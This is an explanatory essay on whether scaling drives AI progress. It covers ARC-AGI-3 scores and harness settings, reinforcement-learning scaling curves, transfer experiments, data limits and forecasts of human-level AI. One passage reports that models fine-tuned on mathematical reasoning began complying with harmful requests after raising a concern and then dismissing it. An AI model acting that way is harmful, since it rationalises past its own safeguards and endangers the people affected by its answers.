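The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The last three figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that does not specify the set-up, so they may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7 per cent. The foundation used 55 of the secret games to test the models up to September. It reserves the other 55 for its annual competition, and scheduled the 2026 results for 4 December.

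### Two scores for one model

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes each grid to the model and sends its action back. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it becomes too long.

The dispute over which harness to use began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the set-up. In one game where no leading model had got beyond the first level, Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it tests every model the same way, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

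The standard score may underestimate what a model can work out, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. But a fair comparison of two models needs the same conditions for both. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

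Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter and reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. But a harness can't supply abilities that the model lacks. Researchers at Duke University had earlier written a harness with a few public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. OpenAI's memory features are general-purpose, and Astra succeeded on nearly all the secret games with them.

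### What the rise shows about generality

Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games about as efficiently as ordinary people, or more so. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had thought models might solve the games, but wrongly expected them to need far more exploration than people. Astra also kept notes in its own compact notation on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. It could not have copied the games' rules from its training text if the games were as new as their designers intended.

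These results count heavily against the strongest form of the coverage reading. A defender could reply that OpenAI may have trained Astra on many artificial games in the same style, and outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the training data. The format had been public since a preview in July 2025, and OpenAI was plainly studying the benchmark before it released Astra. Even so, practice on similar games would have to carry over to secret games with different mechanics, which would be a moderate form of general ability.

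The games are also a narrow sample of what people can learn. Their rules never change, chance plays no part, and every level has a definite solution. ARC Prize gives these as reasons for not calling Astra AGI, and it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The efficiency measure also doesn't cover everything in Chollet's definition. It counts actions within the game, but not computation or what the model learned beforehand. Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game. Human players cost about $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

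Recent results for smaller models suggest that success on one version doesn't guarantee success on another.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

The bottom three solve most of the grid puzzles but almost none of the games. The coverage reading would predict this pattern if practice on similar puzzles explains their scores on versions 1 and 2. But the games also require a model to explore and keep track of a long series of moves, which smaller models may do poorly for reasons other than a lack of practice.

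### Why the results don't isolate pretraining scale

The models in the second table come from different companies and differ in data and post-training as well as size, so the table cannot establish that bigger models generalise better. The rise from Sol to Astra is also hard to attribute to a single cause, because OpenAI credits Astra to its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. To attribute the gain to falling loss, a researcher would need to know both models' pretraining losses on the same text and that nothing else had changed. Switching between the two harnesses changed Astra's score by 37 points with no change in pretraining.

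Chollet and his colleagues at the foundation think that pretraining scale had little to do with progress on the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a model fresh from pretraining can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training text, and reports that such models still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. On their account, progress began when models learned to adapt to a problem while working on it. The paper adds that even reasoning models do well only where the training data cover the subject and answers can be checked automatically. The Decoder reports Chollet's broader complaint that the pursuit of scale blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence.

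Astra's success fits poorly with part of this account. The foundation wrote in March that even the latest reasoning models had limited ability to cope with new domains, and within six months Astra had mastered the games the foundation had built to demonstrate this. Success in the games can be checked automatically, so the result is consistent with the account if OpenAI trained Astra on something similar. But an explanation that credits every success to training data outsiders cannot inspect is as hard to refute as the strong scaling hypothesis.

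The contrary reading is that the models have become better at learning. In a statement that OpenAI published with the model, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said Astra was a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learned to do so. Someone who believes in scaling can add that a larger pretrained model may hold more useful concepts for reasoning, which later training then teaches it to apply to new problems. On this view, poor scores from models that have only been pretrained don't show that pretraining is unimportant.

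Comparing pretrained models with finished ones can't show what pretraining contributed, because the comparison varies only the later training. The missing experiment would give pretrained models of different sizes the same later training and then test them on tasks absent from training.

### Designing a clean test

A clean test would combine sealed tasks, a record of the training data, and models that differ only in scale. ARC-AGI-3 has the sealed tasks but lacks the other two. Researchers who study scaling laws often train models that differ only in scale, but they usually test them on familiar benchmarks.

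The researchers would train one series of models of increasing size on the same text. If they also wanted to vary the amount of text, they would need a second series in which the number of examples related to the test stayed fixed, because otherwise the larger models would also see more examples of a rare task. They would test every model straight after pretraining and again after identical post-training. The harness and the amount of inference computation would have to stay the same throughout.

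Outsiders would need to be able to search all the models' training data, including the post-training data, where developers are most likely to target particular tasks. They would look for copies and paraphrases of the test questions, and count the examples of each kind of task to see whether it was absent or just rare.

People with no connection to the developers would write the tasks after the training data were final. They would run the models on their own computers, so that no question reached a developer's servers, and would use each task only once. Before the test, they would try the tasks on people to check that the instructions and examples were enough to find the answer.

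Test tasks can be too close to the training data or too far from it. A high score may reflect a reused template if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure, and a low score is not very informative if the training and test tasks have nothing in common, since there was nothing to transfer. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn from experience in simulated businesses, addresses this problem in its 24 groups of tasks by spreading individual rules across the training tasks and recombining them in the test tasks. A test of scaling could include tasks at several distances from the training data.

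| Distance from the training data | Example |
|---|---|
| New question, familiar task | A sum with numbers that never appear together in the text |
| New combination of familiar rules | A tax problem in which the dates follow an unfamiliar calendar |
| New rule, explained or shown in the prompt | A game or notation invented for the test |

Every model would also get the same practice with the answer format, using unrelated content, so that small models did not fail just because the format was unfamiliar. Using more tasks makes the scores more precise. A score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points with 55 pass-or-fail tasks, and about 5 points with 400.

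The researchers would publish their predictions before the test. If the general-ability reading is right, scores at all three distances should rise as loss falls, even if the gains are smallest for new rules. If the coverage reading is right, scores should rise steadily on familiar tasks and stay nearly flat for new rules. A flat line would mean little if the tasks were too hard, so some of the new rules would have to be easy enough for the smallest models to get a few right. If scores on new rules rose with size only after post-training, that would support the view that pretraining supplies material that later training puts to use.

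Such a test could begin with the series of smaller models that developers already train to fit their scaling laws. Most of the extra work would then be writing the tasks and letting outsiders search the training data.

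## Separating the effect of scale from other causes of progress

The scaling laws describe pretraining, but companies now scale up other parts of development too. Since about 2024, they have generated more of their training text, spent far more on reinforcement learning, and let models reason at length before answering. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in all these ways, so higher scores alone don't show that lower pretraining loss caused them.

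### What developers changed besides size

The 2022 formula counts training tokens regardless of quality, but the choice of text affects how much ability a model gets from a given loss. Developers now also use models to write some of the training text. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes turning a small specialised collection into a larger and more varied one, and having a model generate extra pretraining text for itself without help from a stronger model. Both methods aim to improve a model without making it bigger or collecting more human writing.

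In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training algorithm makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. Reinforcement learning used to take up a tiny part of the computing budget. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on it for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining computation. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

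Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went into experiments. Such experiments can produce a better training recipe, which can raise scores even if the final training run is no larger.

### Dividing the credit

The cleanest way to separate these causes is to compare models that differ in only one of them. Researchers can also vary one factor over a wide range while holding the others fixed, then fit a curve to the results. But even perfect measurements may not give each cause a definite share of the progress, as these invented scores show.

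| | Little reinforcement learning | Much reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller pretraining run | 30 | 50 |
| Larger pretraining run | 40 | 75 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right adds 45 points. Pretraining accounts for 10 of those points if the developer enlarges the pretraining run first, and 25 if reinforcement learning comes first. The order matters because pretraining and reinforcement learning make each other more effective, so there is no single figure for how much of the gain came from scale.

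Some researchers estimate how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect as a new method. This lets them compare different causes of progress in the same units, though the estimate depends on the benchmark.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after a pretraining run with about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. It was also expensive to use. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, lists a price of $75 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for the earlier GPT-4o. Many people found the model disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. (Transformer is a publication about AI.)

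Reasoning models made large gains in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. GPT-5, released in August 2025, built on that work. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less computation than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training still used little computation. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much for pretraining, so tripling post-training raised the total by only 2 per cent, while tripling pretraining roughly tripled it. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training was at least as useful. It also estimates, roughly and from limited data, that the new methods allowed developers to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining computation. In its illustration,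 a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

The contrast shows that in 2025 a larger pretraining run was not the cheapest way to improve a model at mathematics and code. It doesn't show that the returns from pretraining had fallen below their earlier trend. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as that trend predicted. This only moderately supports pretraining, since OpenAI had two years between the two models to improve its other methods. But the scaling laws never predicted a dramatic change. With the constants from the earlier worked example, ten times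 the computation lowers the predicted loss from 1.94 nats to 1.86.

OpenAI also had practical reasons to pause. It had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. To continue the trend of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed a pretraining run of about 10²⁷ operations, which would probably have used around half of these GPUs for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

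A fair test would have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5, but Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too much time or experimental computation. Computation is also hard to count. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the computation used to train the larger one. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 used 100 to 200 times less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, but puts the effective gap at 70 to 140 times after allowing for differences in design.

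Post-training could not remain a small share of training compute for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to an equal amount in eight months. Tripling it would then take as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

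### The curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how models improve with reinforcement learning. They trained mainly on mathematics problems and held back 1,000 problems from the same collection for testing. The share of attempts that succeeded followed

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R is the success rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.
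- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the success rate that the curve approaches with unlimited computation.
- C_mid is the amount of computation that brings half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

For example, a model might start at 20 per cent and have a ceiling of 60 per cent, with C_mid = 9,000 GPU-hours and B = 2.

| GPU-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|
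| 1,000 | 20% |
| 3,000 | 24% |
| 9,000 | 40% |
| 27,000 | 56% |
| 81,000 | 60% |

These values are invented, but B was about 2 for the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend. With that exponent, four-fifths of the possible gain comes within a ninefold increase in computation. The 2020 power law for pretraining, by contrast, described slow, steady improvement over eight orders of magnitude.

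The curve forecasts well within its own range. In the largest experiment, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

The contrast with pretraining arises partly because Khatri and colleagues trained one model at a time on a fixed set of problems, which it went through repeatedly. Pretraining loss would also level off if a developer trained one model on the same text over and over. The 2020 and 2022 laws describe what happens when the model and the data can grow. The ceiling A therefore applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, not to reinforcement learning in general.

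Several changes raised the ceiling on performance from reinforcement learning. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher one. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed that model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning, although the two also differed in design. In an early version of the training recipe, using a more precise number format in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

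Other researchers have fitted different curves. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that the error rate fell as a power law in computation:

error rate = constant / C^k, where k = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

- N is the number of parameters.
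- k is how efficiently a model learns.
- K_max is the highest efficiency that any model could reach.
- N₀ is the size at which a model has half that efficiency.

Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage shrank above 32 billion parameters. With equal computation, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first because a smaller model can take more training steps. Training on the same problems up to 25 times also did little harm.

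This law has no ceiling, so it implies that the error rate eventually approaches zero. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line that adds a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in computation. The two were often almost identical over the range used for fitting, which makes it hard to choose between a curve with a ceiling and one without. When training continued to nearly twice the computation, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Reinforcement learning therefore has predictable curves, but so far they cover narrower ranges and sets of tasks than the curves for pretraining.

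### Longer answers and repeated attempts

A developer can also improve results without changing the model at all, by letting it reason for longer or try several times. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which longer reasoning was one of several changes that together raised performance. For repeated attempts, part of the curve follows from probability. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is

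1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10 per cent in 10 attempts and 63 per cent in 100, with no change in its loss. However, something has to identify the successful attempt. A program can often do this for code or mathematics, but it is much harder to do for legal advice or a business plan.

Scores on real benchmarks rise more slowly than the formula suggests as attempts increase, because problems differ in difficulty. On the reasoning task BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model succeeded on 3.8 per cent of single attempts. If every problem had that chance, 1,024 attempts would solve practically all of them. The model solved 34 per cent, so it must have had almost no chance on most of the rest.

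The same measure helps show how reinforcement learning changes a model. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model succeeded on 9.9 per cent of single BoxNet attempts and solved 51 per cent of the problems within 1,024 attempts. But on many mathematics tests, the single-attempt score rose while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell. On those tests, the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but no longer solved some that it had solved occasionally before.

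It is hard to tell from such tests whether training has created a new skill. Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods a model used before and after reinforcement learning, on 240 questions with 16 attempts each. About 13 per cent of the later answers used a method that did not appear in the earlier attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the model gained these methods through training, because a method that the original model used 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44 per cent of the time.

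### What pretraining contributes to later training

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, some of the credit for its gains belongs to pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this with chess, where they could control the whole process. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

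Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. This is the kind of interaction shown in the hypothetical table above, where each form of training makes the other more effective. In a smaller check on mathematics, longer pretraining of a language model with a billion parameters had the same two effects.

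For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent as total computation grew. But when Shen and colleagues gave models 16 attempts per puzzle, larger models gained little from reinforcement learning, and extra pretraining often helped more. On the hardest puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, though it also reinforced wrong ones.

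Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview reported by R&D World that better pretraining makes all the later steps easier, because the model starts out more capable and makes fewer mistakes as it learns. The chess results support his claim, and also mean that falling pretraining loss can still matter when most of the visible improvement comes during post-training. However, the chess models practised the same game they had learned in pretraining, so the experiment provides little evidence about breadth of ability.

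### Whether developers must teach each skill

Dwarkesh Patel sees the growth of reinforcement learning as a sign that scale has not produced general intelligence. Companies build environments where models practise for particular programs and professions. He argues that much of this would be unnecessary if models could learn as people do, because a person can pick up an unfamiliar program at work. Sutskever made a related point in his 2025 interview with Patel. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but does less well in later work than a student who practised for 100 hours.

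Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he says, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks a system needs an abstract model of the world, learned from sights and sounds as well as words, and has to act and learn from the consequences. The article compares the 50 hours of supervised practice required of learner drivers in Florida with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving cars. According to the article, though, there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

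Patel's argument is a good objection to the claim that pretraining alone already gives models a human ability to learn, but it is a weaker argument against transfer. Doctors need years of medical training even though they are generally intelligent, and a company may pay for specialised practice simply because a small improvement in coding is worth a lot of money. The question is how much practice at one task improves performance on others, and whether this effect grows with scale.

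Experiments disagree on whether training a model in one domain improves it in others. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics helped with unfamiliar mathematics problems of varying difficulty but gave only marginal gains in coding and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. The comparison is not quite even, because Gemma had already been through post-training and Qwen had not. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task.

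Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes some strategies more common, and the shift carries over to similar problems. In the limit of long training, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem is

P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities come from the model before reinforcement learning. Suppose that a model would choose three strategies with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and that training favours the first two. If only the second works on the new problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 30 per cent to 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. If only the third works, the chance falls to zero. Practice can therefore help or harm other skills without adding any strategy that the model lacked.

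### The same practice at different sizes

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether stronger models gain more from the same training. They started with pretrained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with no further training, and trained each on the same 20,480 worked solutions to mathematics problems. A larger model had written the solutions, including its full reasoning. The method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, not reinforcement learning.

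The largest model improved across many fields. The two mid-sized models made smaller gains, and the smallest gained little or got worse on every benchmark, including mathematics.

| Test | 8 billion, before and after | 14 billion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 12.0% → 47.7% | 14.7% → 66.0% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1% → 31.0% | 37.5% → 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 39.7% → 48.5% | 44.1% → 63.3% |
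| Broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 55.2% → 69.5% | 61.8% → 74.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 54.8% → 56.6% | 64.2% → 68.9% |

The larger model gained more on every test except MMLU-Pro. Its 18-point gain in coding is particularly striking, since the practice contained only mathematics.

A second experiment trained the models on an even narrower task, using solutions to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics rose from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent, and its scores in coding and science rose by 6 and 9 points. Ren and colleagues think it had learned general habits such as checking its work and abandoning a bad approach. But it also became slightly worse at following instructions. A different model with 20 billion parameters, which reasoned less well to begin with, gained almost nothing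 in mathematics. A model's ability before this training seems to matter more than its number of parameters.

This is some of the best evidence that scale and transfer support each other, but the gain has other possible explanations. The trained models wrote out long reasoning before answering, so part of the gain came from more inference computation. When the team trained the 14-billion-parameter model on only the final solutions, it scored just 17.0 per cent on competition mathematics. The other tests also covered subjects that appear widely in pretraining text, so the training may have taught the models to make better use of what they had learned in pretraining. That would be a valuable form of transfer, but not evidence that the models can handle tasks absent from their data.

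Training time may explain some of the conflict with other studies. Ren and colleagues found that scores outside mathematics often fell at first and recovered only with further training. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics solutions from a larger model and found that many other skills got worse. But they stopped after about 120 steps, while Ren and colleagues continued for 640.

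Training on long mathematical reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although nobody had trained them to do so. They would output a concern about the request, then reasons to dismiss it, and then an answer. Transfer far beyond the training material is therefore not always a gain in ability.

### Whether these methods count as scaling

Neither the original scaling laws nor Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis covers training that rewards correct answers on problems developers chose. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is broad enough to cover it, because it favours any general method that makes good use of computation. But Sutton has come to doubt language models, and R&D World reports that he praised Marcus for pointing out their limitations.

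*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the broad version by arguing that new methods have repeatedly allowed scaling to continue after older ones stopped turning computation into results efficiently. On this view, it hardly matters if language models in their present form cannot become AGI, because companies would try other ideas, keep the best one, and give it the enormous computing resources they already have.

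The history since 2024 fits this account reasonably well. When larger pretraining runs became too expensive, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning offered better returns, and both improve with more computation. But a claim that includes every future method is a forecast that researchers will keep finding methods that scale. That forecast can't be inferred from scaling laws, and no measured curve shows when researchers will find the next method. The claim is also hard to refute, because a supporter can respond to any failure by waiting for another method.

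Critics can make the opposite mistake. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that there is a new architecture to be found that would bring as large a gain as the transformer did. Marcus takes this as a sign that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling. But in the quoted passage, Altman says only that he expects a better architecture, not that AGI is impossible without one.

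GPT-5's success is not evidence for the original argument under the narrow meaning of scaling, because OpenAI achieved it with less training computation. If scaling is meant broadly, GPT-4.5's disappointing reception is not evidence against it, because pretraining is only one of the methods. The broad meaning also requires new support for the first three premises, because each method needs its own scaling curve, with its own ceiling and costs. Success in mathematics and code is weak evidence of broad ability, because reinforcement learning most often targets those skills.

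## Extrapolating the curves to human level

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the amount of computation used to train it. To predict general intelligence from that law, a forecaster must also name a loss or score that corresponds to general intelligence, give a reason to trust the curve far beyond the models researchers have measured, and show that somebody could obtain the necessary chips, money and text. The cost is the easiest part to calculate.

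### The price of each halving

Scale can remove only the part of the loss above the irreducible 1.69 nats. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example, that part is 0.247 nats. In the table, model size and data each grow tenfold from one row to the next, so computation grows a hundredfold.

| Computation | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
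| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| 10,000× | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.062 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000× | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 0.032 | 1.72 |

Each halving takes about 100 times more computation, so two halvings take about 10,000 times more and three take about a million times more. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted in 2024, each halving takes about 50 times more computation, so two take about 2,500 times more.

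The third row needs about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. Based on the estimate of OpenAI's chips quoted earlier, all the chips the company had at the start of 2025 would have taken about nine months to perform them. The fourth row would have taken over 70 years.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues from figures like these that scaling works badly, even though its products are impressive. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. Under the 2020 law, the computation needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much computation. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord points out that in any other field people would expect a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources. Better algorithms reduce the computation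 needed for each level of accuracy, but in his view they don't change the exponent.

Ord's claim that computation grows as the 20th power of accuracy overstates the problem, because he applies it to the whole loss, including a floor that no predictor could remove. Under the 2022 formula, a model with a loss of 1.94 nats can never halve it. If accuracy means closeness to the floor, computation grows as roughly the 6.5th power of accuracy, which is still very steep. The floor also makes the 2022 curve of loss against computation bend away from a power law. Ord says this bend makes the 2022 results look even worse than the 2020 ones, but it doesn't show that models are learning less efficiently.

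The main reply is that nats don't measure ability. A model can learn a rare skill completely while its average loss falls by only 0.0004 nats, as in the earlier example, and a small drop in loss can carry a model through the steep part of a benchmark's curve. The law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores supports this reply in the middle of the range, but less so near the top, where gains take much more computation. In the earlier illustration of that law, a model needs a thousand times more computation to go from 1 to 56 per cent, and about 2,500 times more to go from 90 to 99 per cent. An employer who wants to hand a job over to a model usually needs performance near the top of the range.

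Ord concedes much of this. He says that progress per year is impressive even though progress per unit of computation is not, and that a model's financial value may rise much faster than its accuracy. A system that could do half of all human work would justify enormous spending. He also cites Epoch AI's estimates that training computation has grown fourfold each year while better algorithms have cut the amount needed to a third. Effective computation therefore grows by a factor of 12 a year, and at that pace a halving would take a little under two years. His argument is thus about how long anyone can afford to continue, not about what a model would be able to do after two or three more halvings.

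### The supply of text

Training data is a constraint as well as chips, since the second halving in the table requires 140 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, according to a 2024 post on AI as Normal Technology, a blog by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They considered whether YouTube transcripts could fill the gap. The site's 150 billion minutes of video would yield about 30 trillion tokens if somebody spoke at 150 words a minute throughout, but much of the video is music, still images or footage of games. Narayanan and Kapoor put the usable speech at much less than Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, and expected filtering to remove at least nine-tenths of that. They don't think text will run out on a particular day, since developers can always get more at a rising price.

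The 2022 formula shows what a fixed supply would do. With 15 trillion tokens, the penalty for finite data is

410.7 / (15 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.084 nats

No model trained on that much text, however large, could get closer to the floor, so the second halving, to 0.062, would be impossible. The re-fitted constants put the limit at about 0.031 nats, and two halvings from the same starting model would end at 0.039, which is just achievable. The data therefore allow either one more halving or two, depending on constants that researchers have already had to correct once.

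Developers can train longer on the text they have by repeating it or having a model rewrite it, and several teams studied this in 2025 and 2026. In small models trained by Qin and colleagues, lowering the loss in these ways raised accuracy by the usual amount. But as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* implies, repetition adds no new examples of a rarely used skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that developers could use model-generated text to increase the overall amount of training data. They saw it as a way to fill particular gaps, such as in mathematics, code or languages with little text online. They made an exception for self-play, in which a system improves by training on data it produces itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did by playing Go against itself. They thought this might work for code but expected it to work in few other open-ended fields. The growth of reinforcement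 learning since then fits that expectation quite well.

### A target: text that passes as human

A forecaster can't work out how many halvings are enough from the price of a halving or the supply of text. The most explicit answer is Epoch AI's "Direct Approach". In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assume that indistinguishability implies competence, so if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good as the scientists at producing such papers. Alan Turing's imitation game relies on the same idea.

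Loss enters the argument in five steps.

1. Subtract the irreducible loss. On the usual interpretation of the formula, what remains measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writers.
2. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text one token at a time. If people would write the next token with probability 0.02 and the model with probability 0.01, that token doubles the odds that a person wrote the text. On average, each token of human text moves the logarithm of the odds by exactly the excess loss.
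3. Let the judge stop once the odds reach a chosen level, such as ten to one.
4. Allow for the fact that people are worse judges, by assuming that they need some fixed number of times as much text.
5. Choose how long a text must pass as human, work out the loss that this requires, and read the computation off the scaling law.

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives the relation in a simple form:

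T ≈ s × ln 10 / (L − 1.69)

- T is the number of tokens the judge reads before deciding.
- s is the slowdown factor, the number of times as much text a human judge needs as an ideal one.
- ln 10, about 2.3, comes from stopping at odds of ten to one.
- L is the model's loss.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, an ideal judge would need about 9 tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown factor of 10 would need about 93. Halving the excess loss doubles these lengths, so doubling the length of text that passes takes about 100 times more computation.

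Liu notes that the derivation involves an approximation. A language model's loss measures how unlikely human text is under the model. But when the judge reads text written by the model, the judge's progress depends on how unlikely that text would be from a human writer. The two quantities are close only when the model already imitates people well.

### What the target costs

Barnett and Besiroglu were interested in transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and thought AI that could automate science would qualify. Epoch AI estimated that the average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long. The computation a model needs to pass as a human writer at that length depends overwhelmingly on how good the judge is at telling them apart.

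| Slowdown factor | Excess loss required | Computation, by the 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 nats | about 2 × 10³⁵ operations |
| 53 | 0.022 nats | about 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 250 | 0.103 nats | about 10²⁶ |

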